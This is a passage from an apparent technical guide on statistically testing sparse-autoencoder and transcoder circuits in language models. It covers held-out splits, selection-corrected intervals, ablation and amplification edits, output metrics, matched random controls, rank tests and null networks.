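Some researchers use the test to decide how many features the circuit contains. They ablate the top 5 features, then the top 10, then the top 20, and stop at the smallest set that passes. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) chose circuit sizes this way in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, on a verification split that was not used to rank the features.

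This is a sound way to choose a size, but it tends to inflate the measured effect, as reporting the best of five values of K does. Because the sets overlap, the bias is usually smaller than it would be with the same number of independent attempts. To remove it, the researcher needs a third split that is used only after the size is fixed.

*Shared relations, specific choices* splits its prompts by template, using six templates for training, two for development and four for confirmation. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also uses three sets, but because the researchers trained their own SAEs. They used 60% of 1,200 text sequences for training, 20% to score the features and 20% for the ablations. Training on the other 40% as well could have fitted the features to the text meant to test them. This is less of a concern with a published SAE trained on a very large corpus.

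With only 200 prompts, a third split leaves few for the final test. Dividing them 120/40/40 gives a final margin of ±0.062 for the feature in the table. Choosing the size by cross-validation within the discovery split usually takes fewer prompts, because all the remaining ones can be used for a single test.

### Choosing features by what they mean

A researcher can avoid splitting the prompts by choosing features with a rule that doesn't depend on the measured effect. In the accountant example, the rule might be to take every feature whose label names a financial occupation. If the labels came from other text, chance patterns in the test prompts can't have influenced the choice, and the researcher can test on all 200 prompts. Neuroscientists do something similar when they choose a brain region from an anatomical atlas.

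The rule may use the model's weights. A label based on the vocabulary tokens that a feature promotes helps predict the feature's effect, but that prediction doesn't depend on which prompts the researcher collected. Selecting labelled features from a pruned attribution graph does depend on the prompt that produced the graph, because pruning favours features with high estimated influence on that prompt. That prompt then belongs to the discovery data, along with any other prompts from the same source.

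It can be hard to tell from the form of a selection rule whether it is independent of the test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues considered selecting voxels by their average response to two conditions and then testing the difference between the conditions. They showed that this selection can bias the result in some designs, even though the two calculations look unrelated. Choosing features by meaning also makes the test less sensitive, because features that match a concept may do nothing, as Bal found. If the ablation has no effect, the reason may be poor labels rather than the absence of a mechanism.

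### Intervals that allow for the selection

Statisticians have also developed ways to select and estimate on the same data. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which widens every candidate's confidence interval until all of them are likely to be right at once. The winner's interval is then valid whichever candidate wins. Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, give the interval for the largest of n estimates as

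y ± z(1 − α/2n) σ,

where y is the winning estimate, σ is its standard error, α is the permitted error rate and z(q) is the point below which a share q of a standard normal distribution lies. With one candidate and α = 0.05, z is 1.96. With 1,000 candidates, it is 4.06.

In the opening example, the top feature scored about 0.055. The uncorrected interval (0.022 to 0.088) wrongly excludes zero, but the Bonferroni interval (−0.014 to 0.123) includes it. For independent normal errors, Zrnic and Jordan also cite a tighter formula that replaces α/2n with α/(n + 1), which lowers the multiplier to 3.89 but hardly changes the interval.

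The Bonferroni correction adjusts for all 1,000 features equally, even if most score far below the top one. Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction adjusts mainly for features that score close enough to the top one that they might have been selected instead. As the top feature's lead grows, the confidence interval approaches the uncorrected one. The method also extends to the top k features and doesn't require the errors in their scores to be independent.

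These guarantees hold on average over all the candidates that might have won. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, point out that intervals that are right 95% of the time overall can still be wrong more than 5% of the time when a particular candidate wins. In their simulation, the zoom correction failed this stricter conditional standard. Splitting the data in half met it, because the second half is independent of the selection made on the first, but it selected worse winners because it used only half the data to choose them. An older conditional method used all the data for selection, but its intervals were almost six times as long as those from their own method. Their method adds a controlled amount of randomness to the selection and corrects for it exactly.

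For a single feature, correcting for selection and splitting the prompts can work about equally well. If the researcher used all 200 prompts to choose the top feature and estimate its effect, the tighter formula would give a margin of ±0.055, compared with ±0.051 from 60 held-out prompts. For the average of ten features, Bonferroni intervals give ±0.057 and the held-out prompts give ±0.016, although a correction designed for averages would give a narrower interval than Bonferroni.

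These methods are also difficult to apply to circuits because they correct the score used for the ranking, such as each feature's mean attribution, whereas a circuit test measures the effect of ablating ten features together. The features interact, so a researcher can't calculate that effect by adding up ten corrected attributions, but can measure it directly on held-out prompts. Selection-corrected intervals are more useful when a researcher ablates every candidate separately and reports the strongest effect.

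### Knockoffs for SAE features

Knockoff methods address the related question of how many features on a selected list are there by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to SAE features in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation from the 32,768 at one layer, without using the labels.

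The method creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each feature. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the real features but carry no additional information about the labels. Enkhbayar then fitted one classifier to the real features and the knockoffs together and computed, for each feature j,

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|,

where β_j is the coefficient of the real feature and β̃_j that of its knockoff. If a feature adds nothing to what the others reveal about the label, W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have W above t. The method selects the features above the smallest threshold t for which

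(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Enkhbayar set q, the target false discovery rate, to 0.1. The resulting threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had W at or below −0.158. If the method's assumptions hold, false discoveries would make up at most 10% of the selected features on average over many repetitions, but more than 13 of these 129 could still be false.

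The assumptions are doubtful here because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, although SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The paper reports the classifier's accuracy (77.4%) only on the sentences used to fit it. Enkhbayar calls the unselected 75% of features noise, but a feature can miss the threshold because its signal is weak or because other features carry the same information.

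The labels describe the sentences, not Pythia's outputs. A feature that passes helps predict whether a review is positive, but the model might never use it. Replacing the labels with the model's own outputs would make the method more relevant, but the proof by Guo and colleagues would still apply, because knockoffs work from recorded activations. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method finds associations and suggests combining it with interventions. The method could shorten a list of candidate features, and the researcher would then ablate the remaining ones on prompts that the knockoff analysis hadn't used.

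## Switching features off and multiplying them

Once the list of features is final, the researcher runs the model twice on each test prompt, first unchanged and then with the chosen features edited, and records how the output differs. To make the edit introduced earlier, the researcher changes the transcoder's activations from z to z′ at each affected layer, adds W_dec(z′ − z) to the MLP output, and runs the rest of the model.

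### The size of the edit

When the researcher multiplies a feature's activation z by a factor m, the MLP output changes by

(m − 1) z d,

where d is the feature's column of W_dec. Zero ablation (m = 0) therefore adds −zd, and fivefold amplification adds +4zd. For the earlier example of a feature with activation 1.5 and direction (0.2, −0.4), amplification adds (1.2, −2.4). Some researchers use negative factors to push a feature past zero. A factor of −4 adds −5zd, which is five times the size of an ablation.

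If the rest of the model responded linearly, amplifying features fivefold would change a logit four times as much as ablating them, in the opposite direction. For example, if ablation lowered the logit by 0.5, amplification would raise it by 2.

Real models follow this prediction only over short distances. Guo and colleagues moved activations along the directions of single SAE features and compared the change in output with the gradient's prediction. When the distance equalled the feature's highest observed activation, the prediction had the right sign for nearly every feature. At five times that distance, the prediction and the actual change differed by more than half in most cases. Fivefold amplification adds four times the current activation, so a feature near its maximum moves by nearly four times that maximum, close to the larger distance tested, while a feature at a tenth of its maximum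 moves by only 0.4 times the maximum. Fivefold amplification made three of the four Qwen-3 models that Mao and colleagues studied worse at a memory task.

When a researcher multiplies features in several layers by five at once, the result depends on whether each feature's original or current activation is multiplied, because edits in earlier layers can change the current one. Suppose feature A has an activation of 1 and supplies half of a later feature B's activation of 2. Raising A to 5 raises B to 6 before B is edited. Multiplying B by five then gives 10 if the researcher uses its original activation and 30 if they use its current one. The circuit-tracer library takes a new value for each feature, so a researcher can use multiples of the activations from the unedited run, which sets B to 10.

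The amount to add still depends on the current activation. The MLP's output already reflects B's rise from 2 to 6, so reaching 10 takes four more units, not eight. Using the original activation can also make an ablation wrong. With A switched off, B falls to 1, so subtracting 2 would leave it at −1 instead of 0.

Zero is a more natural reference value for sparse features than for most of a model's activations. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero usually has no special meaning, and recommend copying in activations from a different prompt instead. But a sparse feature is zero on most text, so setting it to zero gives it the value it has when its concept is absent.

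### Features that are already at zero

Multiplying can't activate a feature that is at zero. To do that, a researcher has to add a fixed amount of the feature's direction or set the feature's activation to a chosen value, which is called clamping. The table compares the operations, using 6 as both the amount added and the clamped value.

| Operation | Change to the MLP output | If z = 0 | If z = 1.5 |
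|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −zd | none | −1.5d |
| Fivefold amplification | +4zd | none | +6d |
| Adding 6 units | +6d | +6d | +6d |
| Clamping to 6 | (6 − z)d | +6d | +4.5d |

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds the same vector at every token of the prompt and of the model's continuation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) instead clamps features and leaves the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. Getting interesting results usually required clamping features outside the range seen on the SAE's training data, and the paper mostly uses values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

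In *AxBench* (2025), a comparison of steering methods, clamping SAE features worked worse on average than adding their directions, although clamping did much better in a 9B model than in a 2B one. Clamping may be safer over long outputs. *Controlling Speaking Rate in Autoregressive TTS via Activation Steering* (2026) explains why for speech models, which generate each step from their own earlier output. Addition shifts the activation again at every step, however far it has already moved, so the shifts accumulate, whereas clamping adds only the amount needed to reach the target.

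That study clamps something slightly different, the projection of the whole activation vector onto a direction. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives the formula for this edit as

h + αv − uuᵀh,

where v is the steering vector, u is the same vector scaled to length 1 and α sets the strength. The last term removes everything that h already has along u, including contributions from other features that point partly the same way. The edit therefore affects more than one sparse feature.

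Multiplication is the most direct way to test a candidate circuit because it keeps the features active on the same tokens and in the same proportions. Adding six units at every token also activates the feature where the model wasn't using it, so the result shows what effects the direction can have rather than what the feature was doing on that prompt. But only addition or clamping can test whether the model failed because a feature was inactive.

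A researcher can also take the values from a second prompt. Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found "California" features on a matching prompt about Oakland. At the "Dallas" token, they multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original value. "Original value" presumably means the value on the Oakland prompt, since the "California" features would have little activation on the Dallas prompt. The model's top answer changed from "Austin", with a probability of 0.44, to "Sacramento", with 0.30.

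### Where the edit applies and what can respond

The Dallas example also shows why token position matters. If the "Texas" features are active only on "Dallas", ablating them at the last token of the prompt does nothing. Changing behaviour that extends over many tokens may require editing every position. For example, while Gemma-2-2B continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, Hanna and colleagues set "Spanish" features to −2 times their original value at every token except the start marker, and the continuation switched to English.

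Next, the researcher decides whether attention patterns may change in response to the edit. Freezing them makes the test match the attribution graph, which treats them as fixed, but hides any effect a feature has by directing attention. Hanna and Ameisen found a likely case of this in rhyming couplets, where some features are active at the end of a line. When they set these features to −5 times their usual value at the end of the first line, the larger Qwen-3 models still wrote fluent text but rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the features help later tokens attend back to the rhyme, an effect that a test with frozen attention would miss.

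The researcher must also choose between measuring direct and total effects. Suppose each unit of an "accountant" feature's activation directly adds 0.1 to the logit of "an" and also raises a "say an" feature by 0.5. Each unit of "say an" adds 0.8 to the same logit, so the total effect of "accountant" is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 per unit. If its activation is 2, ablating it lowers the logit by 1.0 when "say an" can change, and by 0.2 when the researcher freezes "say an" at its original value.

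By default, circuit-tracer recomputes later features after each edit, so it measures total effects. It can also freeze all the other features to isolate direct effects. A third mode, constrained patching, holds MLP outputs fixed over a chosen range of layers, except for the edit itself, and allows indirect effects only after that range. Hanna and colleagues used this mode on layers 16 to 21 in the Dallas example.

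A feature that acts through other features is still a cause of the output, so the main result should normally be the total effect, measured with attention free to change. The direct effect is a useful second measurement because it helps show how the features work.

### Choosing an output measure

The same change in a logit can produce a large or negligible change in probability. Adding x to one token's logit multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by eˣ. The table assumes that the linear prediction holds, so ablating the tested set lowers the correct token's logit by 1 and amplifying the set raises it by 4.

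| Original probability | After ablation | After fivefold amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.9996 |

The features are equally influential in all three rows, but amplification has almost no visible effect in the last one because the probability is already close to 1. Researchers should therefore test amplification on prompts where the output's probability can still rise noticeably. Ablation has little visible effect on probability in the first row because the probability is already low.

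Using log-probability fixes only one of these problems. In the first row, ablation lowers it by 0.99, which is easy to see. In the last row, amplification raises it by 0.02, and no edit could raise it more, because a log-probability can't exceed zero.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, which is the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token. It doesn't saturate the way probability does, and it cancels out anything that promotes both tokens equally. The choice of metric can affect where researchers locate a mechanism. In one set of experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that probability gave more weight to the last token of the subject than logit difference did.

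Logit difference can improve even when amplification damages the model. If the model prefers the wrong token, indiscriminate damage tends to flatten the output distribution, which narrows the gap between the two tokens. Suppose the correct token is "an", its logit is 2 below that of "a", and a destructive edit reduces the gap to 0.5. The logit difference has improved by 1.5, even if "an" is now less probable than before. Reporting the probability of "an" as well would reveal the problem.

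Some behaviours can only be measured by having the model generate text, which is harder to score because a steered model may produce the expected word in the middle of nonsense. In one steering experiment, Hanna and Ameisen had a Claude model judge whether the text was coherent up to that word, and its judgements matched their own on about 80% of 100 examples.

### Why repairing a failure is stronger evidence

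An edit can make a model lose a correct answer for many reasons unrelated to the proposed circuit. It might disturb the model's grammar, its reading of the prompt or some feature that it uses for all kinds of text. The best argument for amplification is that few such disturbances will produce the right answer on a prompt where the model was wrong.

Suppose editing random features breaks 30% of correct answers and repairs 2% of wrong ones, while editing the features that drive the behaviour breaks 60% and repairs 40%. Breakages are then twice as common with the real features as with random ones, but repairs are 20 times as common. One repair is therefore much stronger evidence than one breakage that the edited features drive the behaviour.

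The advantage shrinks when there are only two plausible answers. If a model wrongly predicts "a", an edit that only suppresses "a" may leave "an" as the most likely answer. The researcher should check how often editing random features fixes the same failures before treating repairs as strong evidence.

Amplification doesn't replace ablation. If amplifying features corrects a wrong answer, this shows that they can produce the right answer when they are unusually strong, but not that the model relies on them at their normal strength. Ablating the features on prompts that the model gets right tests whether it does.

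### Planning features in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen used both tests to find out whether language models choose a noun before they write the article in front of it. Their main dataset has 458 English descriptions, 108 of professions and 350 of objects. The correct article is "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105. Each prompt gives one completed example, such as a description followed by "is a therapist", and then a new description that ends in "is".

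Every Qwen-3 model tested got more than 80% of the "a" prompts right. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never chose "an". Accuracy on the "an" prompts rose steadily in the 4B and 8B models and passed 80% at 14B.

The researchers chose the features by meaning, using a fixed rule. A planning feature had to be active on the final "is". It also had to either promote the expected noun (or its beginning) or have that noun in at least five of its ten most activating texts. For the financial-records prompt, the rule selected features related to "accountant". The rule gave similar results to a manual search.

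The rule includes some features that respond to a noun without promoting it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that such features in Gemma-2 models were relatively poor at steering text towards a concept, even when they looked relevant. They may matter more here, because a feature that represents "accountant" can affect the choice of article by activating later features that promote "an".

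Hanna and Ameisen set a model's planning features to zero on prompts it got right and multiplied them by five on prompts it got wrong, then measured the change in the probability of the correct article. Ablation hurt performance on the "an" prompts, and amplification greatly improved it, including in the 4B and 8B models. Both had almost no effect on the "a" prompts.

The researchers conclude that planning features matter more when the model has to overcome its tendency to write "a". Measuring effects as probabilities may explain part of the difference, since a slightly lower logit for "a" barely changes its probability when that starts near 1. But this can't explain why amplification did so little for the "a" prompts that a model got wrong, where the probability had room to rise.

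For comparison, they edited an equal number of random features that were active on the same token. Ablating random features occasionally hurt performance, but multiplying them didn't improve it, so the amplification result is more convincing than the ablation result.

The "accountant" feature might raise "an" directly, without any planning, if the direction it writes happens to resemble the one that promotes "an". To test this, the researchers repeated the edits with all other features frozen. Ablation then did less harm, and amplification hurt about as often as it helped, so most of the original effect must have passed through later features. Steering also gave evidence against a direct effect. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the planning features during unrelated children's stories, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it.

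Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, choosing the article and noun in one step. Hanna and Ameisen answer this with 360 prompts about animals leaving a group, where the number remaining determines whether the next word is "is" or "are". It is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1 dog left" as a unit. Ablation and amplification again worked as expected, but only on the "is" prompts, which had the most planning features. The direct-effect versions of both interventions were again weaker.

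They also tried ten Chinese prompts that require a measure word, which works like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread" and depends on the noun that follows. When they suppressed one prompt's planning features and added another's, the smallest model produced the second prompt's measure word in about 20% of cases, and the larger models did so in at most 52%. Direct effects alone were about half as large, although the attribution graphs often contained no feature for the specific measure word. The later MLPs must therefore have contributed something the transcoders did not capture.

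Neither ablation nor amplification had much effect in Spanish, even when the rule accepted features for the English word as well as the Spanish one. The dataset had 411 descriptions, such as "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is"), which should continue with "el pulpo" ("the octopus"). No model got more than 60% of the feminine "la" prompts right.

The main reason seems to be that few planning features were active, which left little to remove or multiply. The same problem affects some English prompts. When the 4B and 8B models failed to write "an", they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded, whereas the 14B model had many in both cases. Researchers who report no effect from amplification should therefore report how many of the chosen features were active. In the Spanish case, clamping "octopus" features to a positive value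 would test whether the model can choose the matching article once the noun is represented.

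## Random controls and uncertainty

Each intervention yields one number per test prompt, the change in the probability of the target token:

Δp = p(after the edit) − p(before the edit).

Averaging Δp over the test prompts gives the mean change. Mao and colleagues define the causal gap as

|mean Δp for the tested set − mean Δp for the random control|.

The subtraction is meant to remove whatever damage comes from making the same edit to arbitrary features. How well this works depends on which random features the researcher draws and how many sets of them.

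### Why both signs matter

Taking the absolute value makes very different results look alike. In this invented example, every row has a causal gap of 0.20:

| Tested set | Random control | Likely reading of an ablation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.00 | The features support the answer |
| +0.20 | 0.00 | The features suppress the answer |
| −0.50 | −0.30 | Any edit of this kind does heavy damage |
| 0.00 | +0.20 | Only the random features had an effect |

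Readers can tell these cases apart if a paper reports both means with their signs. For one circuit in the smallest Qwen-3 model, Mao and colleagues report means of −0.209 for the tested set and +0.050 for the control, so about a fifth of the 0.259 gap comes from random features raising the probability.

Taking the absolute value also makes noise look like an effect. If the true difference is zero and its standard error is 0.02, the causal gap still averages about 0.016. An interval for the causal gap cannot extend below zero, so researchers should calculate the interval for the signed difference.

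### What a random control should match

The loosest control draws random features from the same layers as the tested set. With a sparse dictionary, almost all of these features will be inactive. If 100 of a layer's 163,840 features are active at the edited token, ten features drawn at random from that layer have about a 0.6% chance of including an active one. Inactive features have zero activation, so the control's mean change will be close to zero regardless of the tested features' effect.

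Requiring the random features to be active at the same token fixes this, but the tested features may still be much more active than the random ones. This is likely when the researcher ranks features by attribution, because the attribution score is multiplied by the feature's activation. Suppose the ten tested features play no special part in the behaviour, and removing any feature lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.02 per unit of activation through general disruption. The mean activation is 8 for the tested features and 2 for the other active features. Ablating the tested set then lowers the log-probability by 10 × 8 × 0.02, or 1.6.

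| What the control matches | Mean activation of control | Change from control | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Layer, token position and being active | 2 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| All of these and activation size | 8 | −1.6 | 0.0 |

Mao and colleagues used the kind of control in the middle row, so some of their gaps could reflect how active the chosen features were. The effects would still be causal, but this would weaken the claim that the features matter because of what they represent.

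In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) matched their random controls by activation size. They compared each feature that responds to a single word with a random feature from the same SAE whose mean activation was within a factor of two. Ablating the single-word features damaged the logit of their own word more than ablating the random features did, even among the quarter of features with the lowest activations.

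*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) ablated 26 features associated with Llama-3.3-70B correcting itself under steering. As controls, it also ablated three separate sets of 26 random features, matched to the selected features on how often and how strongly they were active. Self-correction fell only when the selected features were ablated. Both kinds of ablation had similar effects on the score of the model's first attempt, which suggests that the random ablations were disruptive enough to make a fair comparison.

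Two sets of features with equal activations can produce edits of different sizes. If ten features each have an activation of 8 and write along perpendicular unit vectors, removing them all changes the model's activations by a vector of length 8√10, or about 25. If all ten write along the same unit vector, the length is 80. Features in a circuit often promote the same token, so their directions may be much more alike than those of random features.

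*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds its random control by adding random features one at a time until their combined edit is about as long as the edit under test, so the control may contain more features than the tested set. Guo and colleagues instead divided each set's effect by the length of its edit. After this adjustment, attribution still had an advantage over correlation, rank tests and probe coefficients.

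The researcher also has to decide which prompts to use for the random control features. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) applies the same intervention to them as to the selected features, testing each random feature on up to ten test prompts where it is most active. Random features have a better chance of showing an effect on these prompts than on prompts chosen to suit the selected features.

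With tight matching, few unselected features may be active enough to match the top ten. Those few may belong to the same mechanism and have narrowly missed selection, which would make the causal gap too small. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found evidence that useful features can rank below the cutoff. To steer Gemma-2-2B, they built 32 sets of 100 features, each containing the top 50 and another 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets had higher success rates than the usual top 100. The sets are unsuitable as random controls because half of each consists of top features, but the result is a reason not to draw controls from just below the cutoff.

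Random edits often do very little. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) controlled whether models refused harmful requests by rotating their activations within a chosen plane. Rotating them in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. The exception is a reason to measure the random control's effect in every model instead of assuming it is zero.

A control can also test whether an effect is specific to the behaviour. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) required that ablating the selected features affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones, by a wider margin than ablating an equal number of random features did. It also required that ablating the selected features affect grammatical sentences no more than ablating the random ones did. An ablation that simply damaged the model in general would be unlikely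 to meet both conditions.

### How many random sets to draw

Mao and colleagues drew five random sets and averaged their effects. An average can hide a random set whose effect was as large as the tested set's. For example, if five random sets change the probability by −0.02, −0.05, +0.01, −0.30 and −0.04, their mean is −0.08. A tested set that changes it by −0.25 then has a causal gap of 0.17, even though one random set had a larger effect.

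A rank test takes this into account. If b of w random sets have an effect at least as large as that of the tested set, the p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (w + 1),

a formula that *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves for the closely related case of random permutations. In the example, it gives 2/6, or 0.33.

If the tested set is no different from the random sets, it is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking. With five random sets, it comes first one time in six by chance, so no result can give a p-value below 1/6. With 19 random sets the minimum is 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01.

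Without the added 1s, a tested set that beat all five random sets would have a p-value of zero. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), most published p-values from permutation tests are too low by about 1/m, where m is the number of permutations. For m = 5, the error is about 0.2.

The test is valid only if a tested set with no special role would be typical of the pool the random sets come from. In the activation example above, even a set with no special role would have a larger effect than nearly every random set matched only on layer. Comparing it with 99 of these random sets would give a p-value of about 0.01, and drawing more wouldn't correct for the poor matching.

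Running 99 random sets on 60 prompts takes 5,940 forward passes, which is feasible for most open models because no pass requires a new attribution graph. The researcher should still report the size of the gap between the tested set and the random sets, because a tested set can rank first with a change of only −0.01 if the random sets barely change the output.

### Bootstrap intervals and what they omit

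Researchers usually calculate the interval for a causal gap by bootstrapping over prompts. They draw 60 prompts with replacement from the 60 test prompts and recalculate the difference between the two means. Mao and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

This interval estimates how much the result would change with other prompts of the same kind. It treats the random sets as fixed, although another draw would have given a different control. Suppose the prompts contribute a standard error of 0.010, and the mean effects of random sets have a standard deviation of 0.05. Averaging five sets adds a standard error of 0.05/√5, or 0.022. The bootstrap over prompts alone gives a margin of ±0.020, but including the variation between random sets widens it to ±0.048. With 99 random sets, the combined margin would be ±0.022.

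A researcher can also draw a new random set for each prompt, so that resampling the prompts accounts for variation between both prompts and sets. In this example, 60 prompts with one random set each would give an uncertainty of about ±0.023. But the rank test requires running every set on every prompt, so a researcher who wants both the rank test and this uncertainty estimate has to run both designs.

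The ordinary bootstrap also assumes that prompts are independent. If the 60 prompts come from six documents, ten from each, and half the variance in the effect is between documents, they provide about as much information as 11 independent prompts. The true standard error is then about 2.3 times the bootstrap estimate. The natural correction is to resample whole documents, but six are too few for a reliable interval. Guo and colleagues resampled groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length, and left clustering by template for later work.

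### Testing several circuits

Testing several circuits, like trying several settings on the test split, raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. For 20 circuits, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025, for each one. To reach that in a rank test, the researcher needs at least 399 random sets per circuit.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than 0.05 × (its rank)/m, and accepts that result and all those before it. Like Enkhbayar's knockoffs, it is designed to limit the false discovery rate, here to 5%.

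Cho and colleagues used the procedure for 208 tests, one for each layer in seven combinations of model and SAE, and 178 were significant. With 178 significant results, the procedure's p-value cutoff is about 0.043, while the Bonferroni cutoff would have been 0.00024. Their tests were one-sided, so a layer counted only if ablation lowered the word's logit by more than the matched controls did. A test on absolute changes could also have counted layers where ablation raised the logit.

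### Stopping early

Researchers also get several chances at a significant result when they check the interval during the experiment and stop once it excludes zero. With five equally spaced checks, an ordinary test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 14% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies confidence sequences to this problem. A confidence sequence gives an interval at each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true mean, so the researcher can stop at any point.

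The simplest version starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For n scores between 0 and 1 and an error rate δ, a single interval at a fixed sample size has a margin of

√(log(2/δ) / 2n).

The method allows for checks after every prompt by replacing the error rate δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which sums to δ over all n. At 60 prompts, this widens the margin from ±0.18 to ±0.32, which is too wide for most circuit tests.

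A betting version gives narrower intervals when scores vary little. For each possible mean m, it starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(Y − m) after each score Y, choosing the bet λ from earlier scores only. If m is the true mean, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the interval excludes every m whose capital has reached 20.

Asiaee tested both versions on circuits in GPT-2 Small for sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The score was the share of the original logit difference recovered by patching the circuit's activations from a normal prompt into a corrupted one. For a circuit of 13 attention heads, the betting method needed 102 prompts to establish a mean recovery of at least 0.90, and the Hoeffding method needed 1,875. The scores averaged 0.97 and varied little, so the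 betting method's advantage would be smaller for a circuit with less consistent effects.

A researcher who fixes the number of prompts in advance and checks the results only once doesn't need these methods. They are more useful when each run takes a lot of compute or there is no natural limit on the number of prompts. They don't correct for testing several circuits, so with K circuits, Asiaee suggests giving each an error rate of δ/K.

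### Prompts that move the other way

Suppose ablation lowers the answer's probability by 0.30 on 40 prompts and raises it by 0.15 on the other 20. The mean change is −0.15, with a 95% interval of about −0.20 to −0.10. The features therefore support the answer on average, but they have the opposite effect on a third of the prompts. Adding more prompts would narrow the interval without changing that proportion.

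Steering vectors, which researchers compute from contrasting prompts and add to a model's activations, often push some inputs the wrong way. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found many datasets in which this happened to almost half the inputs. The way the question presented the answer options explained much of the variation, even though the researchers had balanced the options when they made the vectors. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering raised the mean logit difference across datasets for every type of prompt used to build the vectors, but 29% to 43% of samples moved in the opposite direction.

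These figures don't show how often ablating a circuit has mixed effects, but they are a good reason to report the share of prompts on which the output changed in the expected direction, for both the tested set and the random control, and to plot the change for each prompt. A researcher who suspects a cause, such as the order of the answer options, can compare the effects under each order, but should plan the comparison before opening the test split.

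### Networks with random weights

Comparing against random features tests whether the chosen features matter more than others in the same model, but not whether the whole method would also produce a convincing result in a network that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for testing the method on such networks too. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

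In the proposed test, the researcher keeps the network's architecture, randomises its weights, and applies the entire interpretability method to the random network. After repeating this with many random networks, the researcher calculates a p-value the same way as for random feature sets. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value of 0.048.

The paper demonstrates the test with probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes trained to predict the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and it remained after passing through random layers.

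In a third experiment, the researchers trained probes to predict the location of named places from the activations of Pythia-160M. They then randomised the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, which is evidence that the trained layers had learned something about geography beyond what the embeddings contained.

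The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail. The examples here apply them to circuits:

| Failure | Example in a circuit test |
|---|---|
| Estimation error | The gap changes with the prompts or random sets, or nobody corrected for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best set of ten features accounts for little of the behaviour |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible circuits fit the results equally well |
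| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A researcher measures one token's probability and claims that the model plans ahead |

Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and comparisons with suitable null networks can reveal much of the mismatch between measurements and claims. Neither resolves non-identifiability, which the paper treats as the deeper problem.

Networks with random weights are harder to use as controls for ablation tests than for probes. A transcoder trained on the real model won't describe a randomised one, so the researcher would have to train new transcoders for every random network. A random network also can't perform the behaviour, so ablation may have little to destroy, and finding a larger effect in the real model may prove very little.

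The paper lists alternatives that need less computation, including randomising only some layers, using partly trained checkpoints and shuffling labels. In a circuit test, the researcher could shuffle labels by giving each discovery prompt another prompt's answer before computing the attributions. The researcher would then test the resulting top ten features on the held-out prompts with their correct answers. If those features did as well as the original ten, the top-ranked features probably matter for any answer in that format.

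## Rules for declaring a circuit verified

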